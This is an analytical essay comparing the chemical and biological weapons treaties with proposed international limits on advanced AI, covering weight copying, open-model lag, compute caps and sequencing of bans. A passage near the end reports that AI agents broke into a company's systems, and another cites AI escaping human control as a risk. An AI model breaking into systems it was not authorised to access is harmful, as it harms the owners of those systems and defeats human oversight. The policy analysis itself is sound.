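| Stockpiles destroyed | **Unknown.** The United States destroyed its stock by 1973. Nobody verified what happened to the Soviet one. | **Good.** Inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 declared tonnes. Syria and Libya hid some weapons. |
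| Programmes ended | **Mixed.** No state now admits to having one. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, and South Africa ran a smaller one in the 1980s. | **Fairly good.** The large American and Russian programmes ended. Syria kept some capability, and the Novichok attacks suggest that Russia did too. |
| Uses prevented | **Fairly good.** No confirmed use on a battlefield since 1975, but some murders with toxins. | **Poor in two wars.** Repeated attacks in Syria and Ukraine, and several poisonings. |

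The last row is the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows how many attacks the bans prevented. Armies rarely used biological weapons before 1972 either, except mainly for Japan's attacks in China, so the BWC can explain only part of why they have rarely been used since. The CWC might look more effective when compared with a world where Assad had kept all of Syria's 1,300 tonnes.

Private attackers also make the bans' record harder to judge. According to the FBI, a scientist at the US Army's defensive laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, using anthrax that the BWC allowed the army to keep.

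### Inspectors or the weapons themselves

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, has not done better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, on every measure, so inspections alone do not explain the results. It has done better on stockpiles, clearly because of the inspectors. OPCW staff watched Russia burn or neutralise 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent, so that destruction is confirmed, but what happened to the Soviet anthrax is still unknown.

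The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, has done worse at preventing use than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. Differences between the weapons explain this much more easily than the inspections do. A commander who drops tear gas into a trench can see the result within a minute. Chlorine is cheap and easy to obtain, and neither gas spreads from person to person. Biological weapons have slow and unpredictable effects, and such features helped persuade American officials to give them up in 1969 and have also discouraged others from using them.

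The evidence about programmes is less clear. Inspectors did not stop Syria from hiding bombs, but their doubts were on record from 2014, and members eventually punished Syria. Under the BWC, which has no inspectors, American suspicions about Sverdlovsk led only to a dispute over whether contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak there. But with or without inspectors, outsiders learned the most important facts about the Soviet, Syrian and Libyan programmes from defectors or after a change of government. Iraq was partly an exception, because inspectors there had found suspicious imports before a senior official defected.

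No member of the CWC has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. Governments may fear a retaliatory request, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

Two treaties are also too few for a proper comparison. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran during the Cold War, while the CWC took effect in 1997, when Russia was poor and fairly cooperative. If the biological weapons treaty had provided for inspections when it took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union would probably have refused inspectors entry to its military sites, as Russia did in the 1990s.

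### How many agreements have no oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. In the top group, an independent body checks compliance. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns. The fourth group has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about 50.

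That percentage is weak evidence. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026, and the article does not explain how it assigned agreements to groups. At least one description is doubtful, because it lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of "independent inspection", although the superpowers checked those by satellite. A heading also states that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the figure is a share of agreements, so a minor agreement between two neighbours counts as much as the CWC.

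Wan and colleagues call the agreements without oversight fragile, but they did not measure whether states kept the agreements, so their count cannot show that states broke these more often. Some may have needed no inspectors because a violation would have been obvious. The count does show that governments often sign arms agreements without arranging to check compliance, so the BWC is not unusual in lacking verification.

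### Whether a ban without inspections is worthless

The R Street Institute complained that under the BWC, honest countries disarmed while the Soviet Union cheated. A stronger version of this complaint is that a ban without inspections is worthless because only those who would have refrained anyway obey it.

CBW Events, by contrast, argues that germ weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and that the BWC played a major part in this. The evidence is suggestive. Before 1972 several governments had open programmes or made little secret of them. Since then no government has claimed a right to germ weapons, so a general cannot ask a parliament for money to build them, and a country cannot buy them openly from an ally. Low military value probably accounts for some of this restraint, but it did not deter the Soviet Union, Iraq or South Africa.

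Secrecy also burdened the Soviet Union. It had to disguise weapons factories as pharmaceutical plants, keep scientists from publishing their best work and falsely blame tainted meat when an accident killed its own citizens. Soldiers could not train openly with the weapons. The programme still grew for more than fifteen years, so a superpower could clearly bear these burdens, but a poorer country would find them harder to bear.

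Countries that complied with the ban on biological weapons lost less than the R Street Institute implies. The United States gave up weapons it did not want, and the Soviet Union never used its own against the United States. This was partly luck, because if the two had gone to war in the 1980s, Americans would have faced plague and smallpox weapons that their government did not know about.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was secretly doing the same work. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the old weapons plants were derelict. By then the Soviet programme had been running for almost two decades. Inspections might have given honest officials in Moscow an argument for stopping earlier, although the military probably would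 not have listened.

An unverified ban on certain AI systems would probably stop more work than the Biological Weapons Convention did, because private companies do much of the leading AI work in public. They could no longer sell the banned systems, raise money to build them or publish research on them. A secret state project would lack the companies' customers and find it harder to recruit. But a secret hacking model, unlike a germ weapon, would be useful in peacetime, so the drawbacks of secrecy would need to be much greater to deter a government from keeping one.

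## Whether a possession ban can work on AI models that can be copied

A government that promised to give up a hacking model but secretly kept it would only have to hide computer files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot publishes them in compressed files totaling about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The files would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection could transfer them in about a day and a half.

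### Gas, germs and files

The OPCW could verify the destruction of declared chemical weapons because each tonne Russia burned reduced its stockpile by a tonne. If Russia had hidden 1 per cent of its 40,000 tonnes, it would have kept 400 tonnes, a serious but limited arsenal. But a company that deleted 99 of its 100 copies of an AI model would still have all of the model's capabilities.

Inspectors could watch an AI company wipe every listed drive that held a banned model, but they could not check a drive that nobody had listed. Even an honest company would therefore struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy. Iraq had the same difficulty after 1991, when it could not prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons. The AI company's task would be even harder, because deleting a model leaves no physical evidence like the scrap metal from a demolished bomb.

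Biological agents are easier to copy than poison gas but harder to copy than model files. A laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from a tiny sample, and the BWC doesn't try to eliminate samples.

Governments have also struggled to account for small amounts of biological material on their own territory, even when no foreign government was trying to deceive inspectors. In 1975 a US Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough for thousands of lethal doses, although President Nixon had renounced toxin weapons five years earlier. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories agreed to destroy their samples or send them to one of two official stores, now in Atlanta and Siberia. But in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s, some still holding live virus.

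A forgotten vial of smallpox is dangerous, but turning it into a weapon requires equipment, supplies and staff that outsiders may notice. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme by tracing its purchases of growth medium. Experience with the BWC suggests that a possession ban on something that multiplies works, when it works at all, by stopping weapons programmes rather than by removing every sample.

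Making a virus may no longer require a sample of it. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. They worked from a published genetic sequence, which, like an AI model, is a computer file.

Model weights are like a germ sample that never decays and never has to be regrown. Running them still takes hardware, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. Tom's Hardware reports that a configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. These chips are roughly equivalent to the fermenters in a germ weapons programme. But lawful AI services use the same chips, and running a model doesn't use them up, so chip purchases would reveal less than Iraq's purchases did.

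### From training to imitation

Governments have the most control over a dangerous capability before anyone trains a model that has it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can do it. An inspector at the data centre can stop the work before there is a model to copy.

A possession ban could work tolerably well just after a model is trained, when the weights are usually in the developer's data centres. Governments know who holds them and can order the company to delete them, lock them away or limit who uses them. Secret backups are possible, but only a few employees could have made them, and one of them might reveal the copies. The ban would be more likely to work if governments had controlled the copies from the day training finished.

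Theft of model weights is hard to detect because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inventory would show nothing missing, whereas it would reveal the loss of 20 tonnes of nerve agent. A treaty could require strong security at AI companies, but if weights had already been stolen, no search could prove that the thief had deleted the copy.

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as theft on a much larger scale, but it begins with a public decision by a known company, which governments could forbid. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and has so far chosen not to impose one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, campaigns for open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it does not cover open ones,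 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

After a model's weights are published, governments could order hosting sites to remove them and punish people who share them. This would deter businesses and casual users but would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service that had already downloaded the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation.

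Even deleting every copy of a model would not remove the capability for long, because other developers can imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a leading model's answers. The leading model's company can close suspicious accounts, but a distiller's questions may look like any other customer's. Imitation is imperfect, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse than the best American models at offensive hacking. To stop imitation, governments would again have to control training, at every developer able to imitate a leading model.

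### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long a possession ban on a new capability would remain practical. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, using a score that combines results from many tests. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

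Government evaluators have mostly found somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, with an American model from the previous December, implying a six-month lag.

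Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

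These figures may well be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them for public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that tests may overstate the gap in some cases, because some outside services that run open models may make them perform worse.

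An average can also hide sudden jumps. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models. A ban on possessing models with the abilities that appeared in April might therefore have stayed practical for longer than Epoch's average suggests.

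A lag of three to eight months still leaves very little time for diplomacy. The BWC took almost three years to go from Britain's draft to signature, even though it had few determined opponents. If states began negotiating a treaty in response to a newly discovered capability, anyone could probably download a model with that capability before the treaty opened for signature.

Some dangerous abilities have already spread this way. Developers may publish the fix for a software flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

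### Controlling chips, training and research

Scher and colleagues largely avoid the problem of copying in their draft agreement, because they regulate the making of models. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, and set these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. The developer has to show them its code and data and use only methods from an approved list.
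- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 21 times the limit.

To enforce the limits on training, governments would control chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues therefore borrow the CWC's rule that inspectors must watch the destruction, but they apply it to hardware, which cannot be copied.

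The size of the cluster limits how fast anyone could cheat. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The accompanying notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe 16 chips as twice the limit the book calls clearly safe.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite hard. To find clusters the agencies miss, they would rely on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers. These methods might work in a country that wanted to obey the agreement, but a government hiding its own small clusters would be much harder to catch. However, each small cluster could train models only slowly, and connecting several over long distances is inefficient with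 current methods.

The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would weaken the limits. The restrictions cover improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and advances in designing or manufacturing AI chips. An international body would sort the restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research.

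These rules depend on people more than on equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. But millions more people have at least basic knowledge of the field, and the description of a training method can be shorter than an email. The draft cites US export controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent, but a discouraging one, since strong encryption had spread around the world by then.

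The research rules face a similar problem, because methods can be copied too. Governments can forbid a company to publish a better method, but they can't make other researchers forget it once it is public. The rules would probably work best against large, open research programmes, which need salaries and chips, and worst against a few people with a new idea.

### What happens to existing models

The agreement would not make people delete existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using the many whose weights are public. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models from early 2026. Anyone who already had DeepSeek V4 Pro could lawfully keep it, although training a new model on the same scale would take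 almost ten times the compute the agreement allows.

Scher and colleagues would instead limit how far people could improve these models. Any further training of a model made before the agreement would count as post-training, the stage in which developers refine an existing model, and could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. This should prevent large, expensive upgrades at known data centres, but it would not prevent small upgrades. At the speed the draft assumes, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach the limit in about 73 days, and its owner could then keep training. The university project that added reasoning to a model for under $5,000 would probably have stayed below even the 10²² FLOP at which training requires approval.

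The agreement might still restrict how people run the largest models, though it was not written for that purpose. Besides limiting computing capacity, it caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes to prevent secret training spread over several sites. Kimi K3's files are larger than that, so anyone who wanted to run the whole model at full speed would need a monitored facility, where inspectors could in principle see what it was doing.

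The hardware needed to run large models would restrict their use only to a limited extent, and that restriction might not last. Users can shrink a model, with some loss of quality, or run it more slowly from ordinary memory. Many smaller models already fit on a single chip. Tom's Hardware reports that on one widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched models that had been the best available a year earlier or less. If that pattern continued, hardware requirements would delay access to a published capability by perhaps a year.

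Scher and colleagues accept these gaps partly because they thought it was not obvious that the AI systems of August 2025 could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old. Scores on Epoch's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, an increase about as large as the gap Epoch found between open and closed models.

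### How a fixed limit loses its effect

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less strict as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, it falls to one twenty-seventh in three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that used the methods available when the limit was set.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After three years, a 10²⁴ run matches today's | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Time to reach that new limit on 16 H100s |
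|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.4 days |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 hours |

Epoch estimates that GPT-5's training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. At a threefold yearly gain, a lawful run after three years would be equivalent to a little less than half of GPT-5's training. At sixfold it would be equivalent to more than three times GPT-5's training, and at sixteenfold about 60 times.

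The threefold rate has the best support. Scher and colleagues take it from Anson Ho and others' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). *Algorithmic Progress* compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That interval means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

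Sixfold lies just above the top of that interval, so it is a plausible fast case if progress has sped up since 2023. Sixteenfold is a pessimistic case, and no long-run average in Ho's analysis comes close to it. Epoch's figures for individual models make it hard to rule out, however:

- DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute. That implies a gain of at least 2.8 times a year.
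- GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months earlier, with less than a seventh of the compute. That implies more than 11 times a year.

Comparing single pairs of models is crude, because Epoch has to estimate how much compute closed companies used, and the later model may have gained from imitating a leading model as well as from better methods. A halt would leave no new leading models to imitate, so the second figure probably exaggerates how quickly a limit would lose its effect. It is still a reason not to assume the slowest rate.

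Governments could respond by lowering the limit. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could block the change. A more basic problem, shown in the table, is that even at the threefold rate, after three years an unmonitored cluster could reach the new limit within a month. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to cut the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to less than one, and would soon be supervising ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be wrong anyway.

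The plan therefore depends heavily on its research restrictions. If they halved the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years would match only what 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do at the start, a change that governments could manage. But one major discovery, made secretly or by accident, could undo that. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho and his co-authors estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would equal about two years of ordinary progress.

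### New models and old ones

The ban on developing weapons transfers to AI better than the ban on keeping them. Training a leading model still requires large, expensive facilities that inspectors can visit, much as making nerve agent requires a factory. A development ban could work for as long as that remains true. That might be several years with effective limits on research, and perhaps only two or three without them, so governments would have to treat the ban as a way to gain time. The CWC's drafters did not face this time limit, because they did not have to worry that people might soon be able to make sarin with household equipment.

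A ban on possessing models could work for systems that a few known companies have built and not released. Governments could require those companies to keep the weights in monitored facilities, restrict access and eventually delete them. Rival governments would suspect hidden copies, as the United States suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, so such a ban would reassure them much less than the destruction of chemical weapons did. It would still prevent a company from selling or publishing the model and lower the chance of theft.

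For models already published, a possession ban would mostly take them away from people who obey the law, including defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A ban on holding GLM-5.2 would have taken it away from Hugging Face but not from any hostile state that had a copy. Governments could reasonably forbid companies to host the most dangerous published models or run them on a large scale, since those activities need hardware and customers. They would also have to protect power grids and hospitals on the assumption that attackers have kept the files.

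## Whether a use ban has to come before a development ban

A development ban on AI would work best if it took effect before anyone trained the models it forbids, which leaves little time for a treaty on use to come first. Yet Zanders argues from the debates of 1925 that governments could not restrict other activities involving a weapon until they had banned its use everywhere. Biological and chemical weapons did follow that order. The Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925, and development bans followed 47 years later in the BWC and 68 years later in the CWC. If AI had to follow the same order at the pace of the BWC, a treaty on use signed today would lead to a development ban in the 2070s.

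### What the Geneva Protocol contributed

Zanders notes that the diplomats who agreed on the Geneva Protocol in 1925 expected a general disarmament treaty to follow, which the League of Nations began negotiating in 1932. The British draft of 1933 built directly on the Protocol's use ban, because it outlawed holding ordinary chemicals only where a state intended to break that ban. If those negotiations had succeeded, the development ban might have followed the use ban by about ten years. The actual gaps include a world war and most of the Cold War, so they are a poor guide to how long such a sequence must take.

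The American record, however, does not fit well with the view that the use ban caused the BWC. President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 mainly because his officials saw little military value in them, and the United States had not yet ratified the Protocol. It completed its ratification of the BWC on 26 March 1975 and of the Protocol on 10 April, so the ban on possession bound it 15 days before the ban on use did. Nixon's 1969 decision had renounced both the use and the possession of germ weapons, so the United States already had a policy against using them, but it had no treaty obligation.

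The Protocol still probably made both later treaties easier to negotiate, though it is hard to find evidence that it did more. The prospect of American ratification seems to have encouraged the Soviet Union to accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, and without the Protocol, UN teams would have had weaker grounds for investigating Iraq's gas attacks. But the CWC had to wait until the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, and the ban on use does not explain why that happened in 1987.

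### Treaties that followed a different order

Governments have banned other weapons in several different orders.

| Treaty | Use | Making and keeping | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration on expanding bullets, 1899 | Forbidden in war between parties | Lawful | Use ban only |
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 (gas) | Described as already prohibited | Manufacture and import forbidden to Germany | Manufacturing ban six years before the Geneva Protocol |
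| NPT, 1968 | Lawful under the treaty | Forbidden to all members except five | Acquisition ban first |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Forbidden | Lawful, but transfer forbidden | Use ban only |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Together, after weaker rules on use |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Together |

The NPT is the clearest exception to Zanders's order. Most of its members promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, although no general treaty forbade using them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans both use and possession, but Finke points out that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it. For more than half a century, therefore, governments have limited who may acquire these weapons, without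 first agreeing to outlaw their use. The NPT is weaker evidence that states will give up weapons they already have, because its five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs.

Zanders could reply that a tank of chlorine, unlike a nuclear bomb, is not recognisable as a weapon. Zanders's narrower claim is that a ban on use is the "precondition" for the general-purpose criterion to work. That seems right to the extent that a rule which sorts chemicals by purpose has to treat some purpose as illegitimate. But the treaty that contains the rule can also declare the purpose illegitimate, as the CWC does, and the BWC relies on a list of peaceful purposes instead. A limit on training compute would not need a use ban, because it does not depend on purpose, but a ban on models held for hostile hacking would need some agreement on which hacking is hostile.

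The Versailles clause is ambiguous evidence, because it restricted manufacture on the basis that use was already prohibited. The victors also imposed it on Germany, so it shows little about what states will accept voluntarily. The German army evaded it by testing gas with the Soviet Union at a secret site near the Volga from the late 1920s until 1933.

The protocol on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant specialising in the laws of war, argues that the protocol shows states can act before a weapon becomes normal on the battlefield. The protocol left range-finding lasers lawful. The ban came only just in time, because a Chinese company was already advertising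 a blinding laser in 1995. It also seems to have discouraged development without forbidding it, since the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes around the time negotiators adopted the text. But few armies had invested in such lasers, and soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy, so the case is a weak guide to technologies that armies badly want.

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on the use of landmines but could not agree on a ban, because the CCW works by consensus. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated one separately and signed the Mine Ban Convention in 1997. Nunn sees this as a case where rules on use fell short and states had to bypass them. A defender of Zanders's order might answer that years of argument about use had built the campaign for a ban. Both accounts are plausible and consistent with the dates.

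Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, are a clearer test case. No earlier treaty had specifically banned or restricted their use, and the 2008 convention banned use, production, stockpiling and transfer at once. By the end of 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined this convention or the one on landmines. Willing states can therefore skip a separate use ban, but a treaty on advanced AI would accomplish very little without the United States and China.

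Most bans on use have not led to bans on possession. The rule against expanding bullets is more than 125 years old, and police forces in many countries still buy them lawfully. The rule's early record was also poor because colonial powers claimed that it applied only to wars among European nations, according to Lena Trabucco's Hoover Institution article. The blinding-laser protocol has had no successor in 31 years. Perhaps nobody saw a need for a further ban in either case. But anyone who expects a use ban on AI to grow into a development ban is relying on the exceptional history of chemical and biological weapons.

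### How a use ban can help or hinder a wider ban

A use ban can prepare for a wider ban by stigmatizing a weapon until few people in the armed forces will argue for keeping it. Funding goes elsewhere, and skills fade. Zanders notes that after the First World War, armies remembered how to make gas but gradually forgot how to fight with it. In 1918, soldiers in the forward trenches wore masks for 48 hours or longer, a level of discipline he says no army reached again.

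The same ban can also make possession easier to justify, because a government can present its stock as insurance against violators. The programme then acquires factories, specialist troops and suppliers, and the people involved lose something if the government later agrees to disarm. France ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1926, before any other major power, yet it helped Belgium with a gas programme in the 1920s and 1930s. A ban may even encourage interest in a weapon. Shiro Ishii, who led Japan's germ warfare programme, reportedly reasoned that such weapons must be effective if diplomats had made the effort to ban them.

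The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas seems to have both encouraged countries to stockpile it and, much more slowly, discouraged them by giving it a bad reputation. Arsenals grew over the next two decades, although some of that growth would have happened anyway because Europe was rearming. The bad reputation took so long to have an effect that sixty years after the Protocol, the US Congress still agreed to pay for new chemical weapons.

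A possession ban can delay a government that changes its mind, even when stigma does not stop it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the Mine Ban Convention because they feared Russia, despite the stigma against mines. But Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining, so it would have to make or buy new ones before it could lay any. A state that left a treaty banning only use could use its existing stockpile immediately. Deleting an AI model would delay a state less if it could download another copy.

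A use ban would probably do little to discredit AI models that can hack. Gas fell out of use in peacetime because armies practised with it only to prepare for gas warfare. Security staff test their own networks with hacking models every day, so a promise not to attack power grids would not make those skills fade or cut off funding. Banks and software companies, as well as armies, would want to keep such models. Machines that select and kill people by themselves have fewer civilian defenders, so a use ban might do more to discredit them.

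### Two sequences proposed for AI

Scher and colleagues describe one way to reach their proposed ban on superintelligence in six stages. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It begins with limits on use, with the American and Chinese leaders promising to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to use it to attack critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Both governments would also start tracking AI chips and researching ways to verify later rules.

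In the second stage, the two governments would tell each other, confidentially and once a year, what their most consequential AI systems could do and where their data centres were. They would also give notice of the largest training runs. They would negotiate limits on training and research only in the third stage, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages cover making superintelligence safe and then introducing it. Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages.

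The opening promise has the same weakness as the Geneva Protocol, because it lets each state keep its attack models for retaliation. Scher and colleagues reduce the danger by combining the promise with chip tracking, which would prepare inspectors for a later ban. The Protocol included no such preparation. If the two governments went no further than the promise, they would have a use ban while their stock of dangerous models kept growing.

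This gradual approach fits poorly with Scher and colleagues' own argument that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. They justify it by saying that governments lack the political will for the whole agreement but could take the early steps now. They also say that arms control has usually developed in stages. That is true of chemical weapons, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions is an exception.

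Finke (July 2026) would start with the limit on development. He compares his plan with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed to study the damage, and they left binding cuts to a second treaty two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too quickly for such a delay, so a cap on training compute would apply from the first day. Governments would postpone only the decision about when to relax it. Systems at least as powerful as today's would probably remain legal to use, so the plan would limit development without banning use.

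Under Finke's plan the agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. None of the eight sets of treaties that Finke surveyed, which include the NPT and the BWC, specifies conditions for ending the whole arrangement once it has achieved its purpose.

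One condition Finke considers for relaxing the cap on AI development is that AI already in use causes few serious incidents. He thinks few incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Governments might therefore learn little from a mature rule on harmful use about when to relax a rule on development.

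Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A member that saw an outsider catching up could then leave in time to stay ahead. This might persuade nervous governments to join, but it would give their rivals much less security than the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues ask for. Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has another drawback, because companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the five years preparing to train much larger models as soon as it did.

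Finke's order is more suitable if the main fear is a system that nobody can control, since promises about use don't stop anyone from creating one. Scher and colleagues' stages look easier to begin, because the first would require roughly the kind of promise that the United States and China have already made about nuclear weapons.

### Where the talks stood in late November 2026

The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons left open whether states would limit use, development or both. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which was more disappointed, wants states to prohibit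 autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of the rest.

A new CCW protocol would probably deal mainly with use, as the existing ones do. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes that any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. Supporters could instead follow the landmine campaign and write a separate treaty that also covered development. They have enough support, since in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Nunn thinks a separate forum may be necessary. It would produce stronger rules for its members, but the states most likely to build these weapons could decline to join.

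Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold their own talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply that the talks will be about banning superintelligence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. They also expect to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Shared tests could be useful if the two countries ever negotiated a capability ban, but sharing them does not oblige either country to hold a model back.

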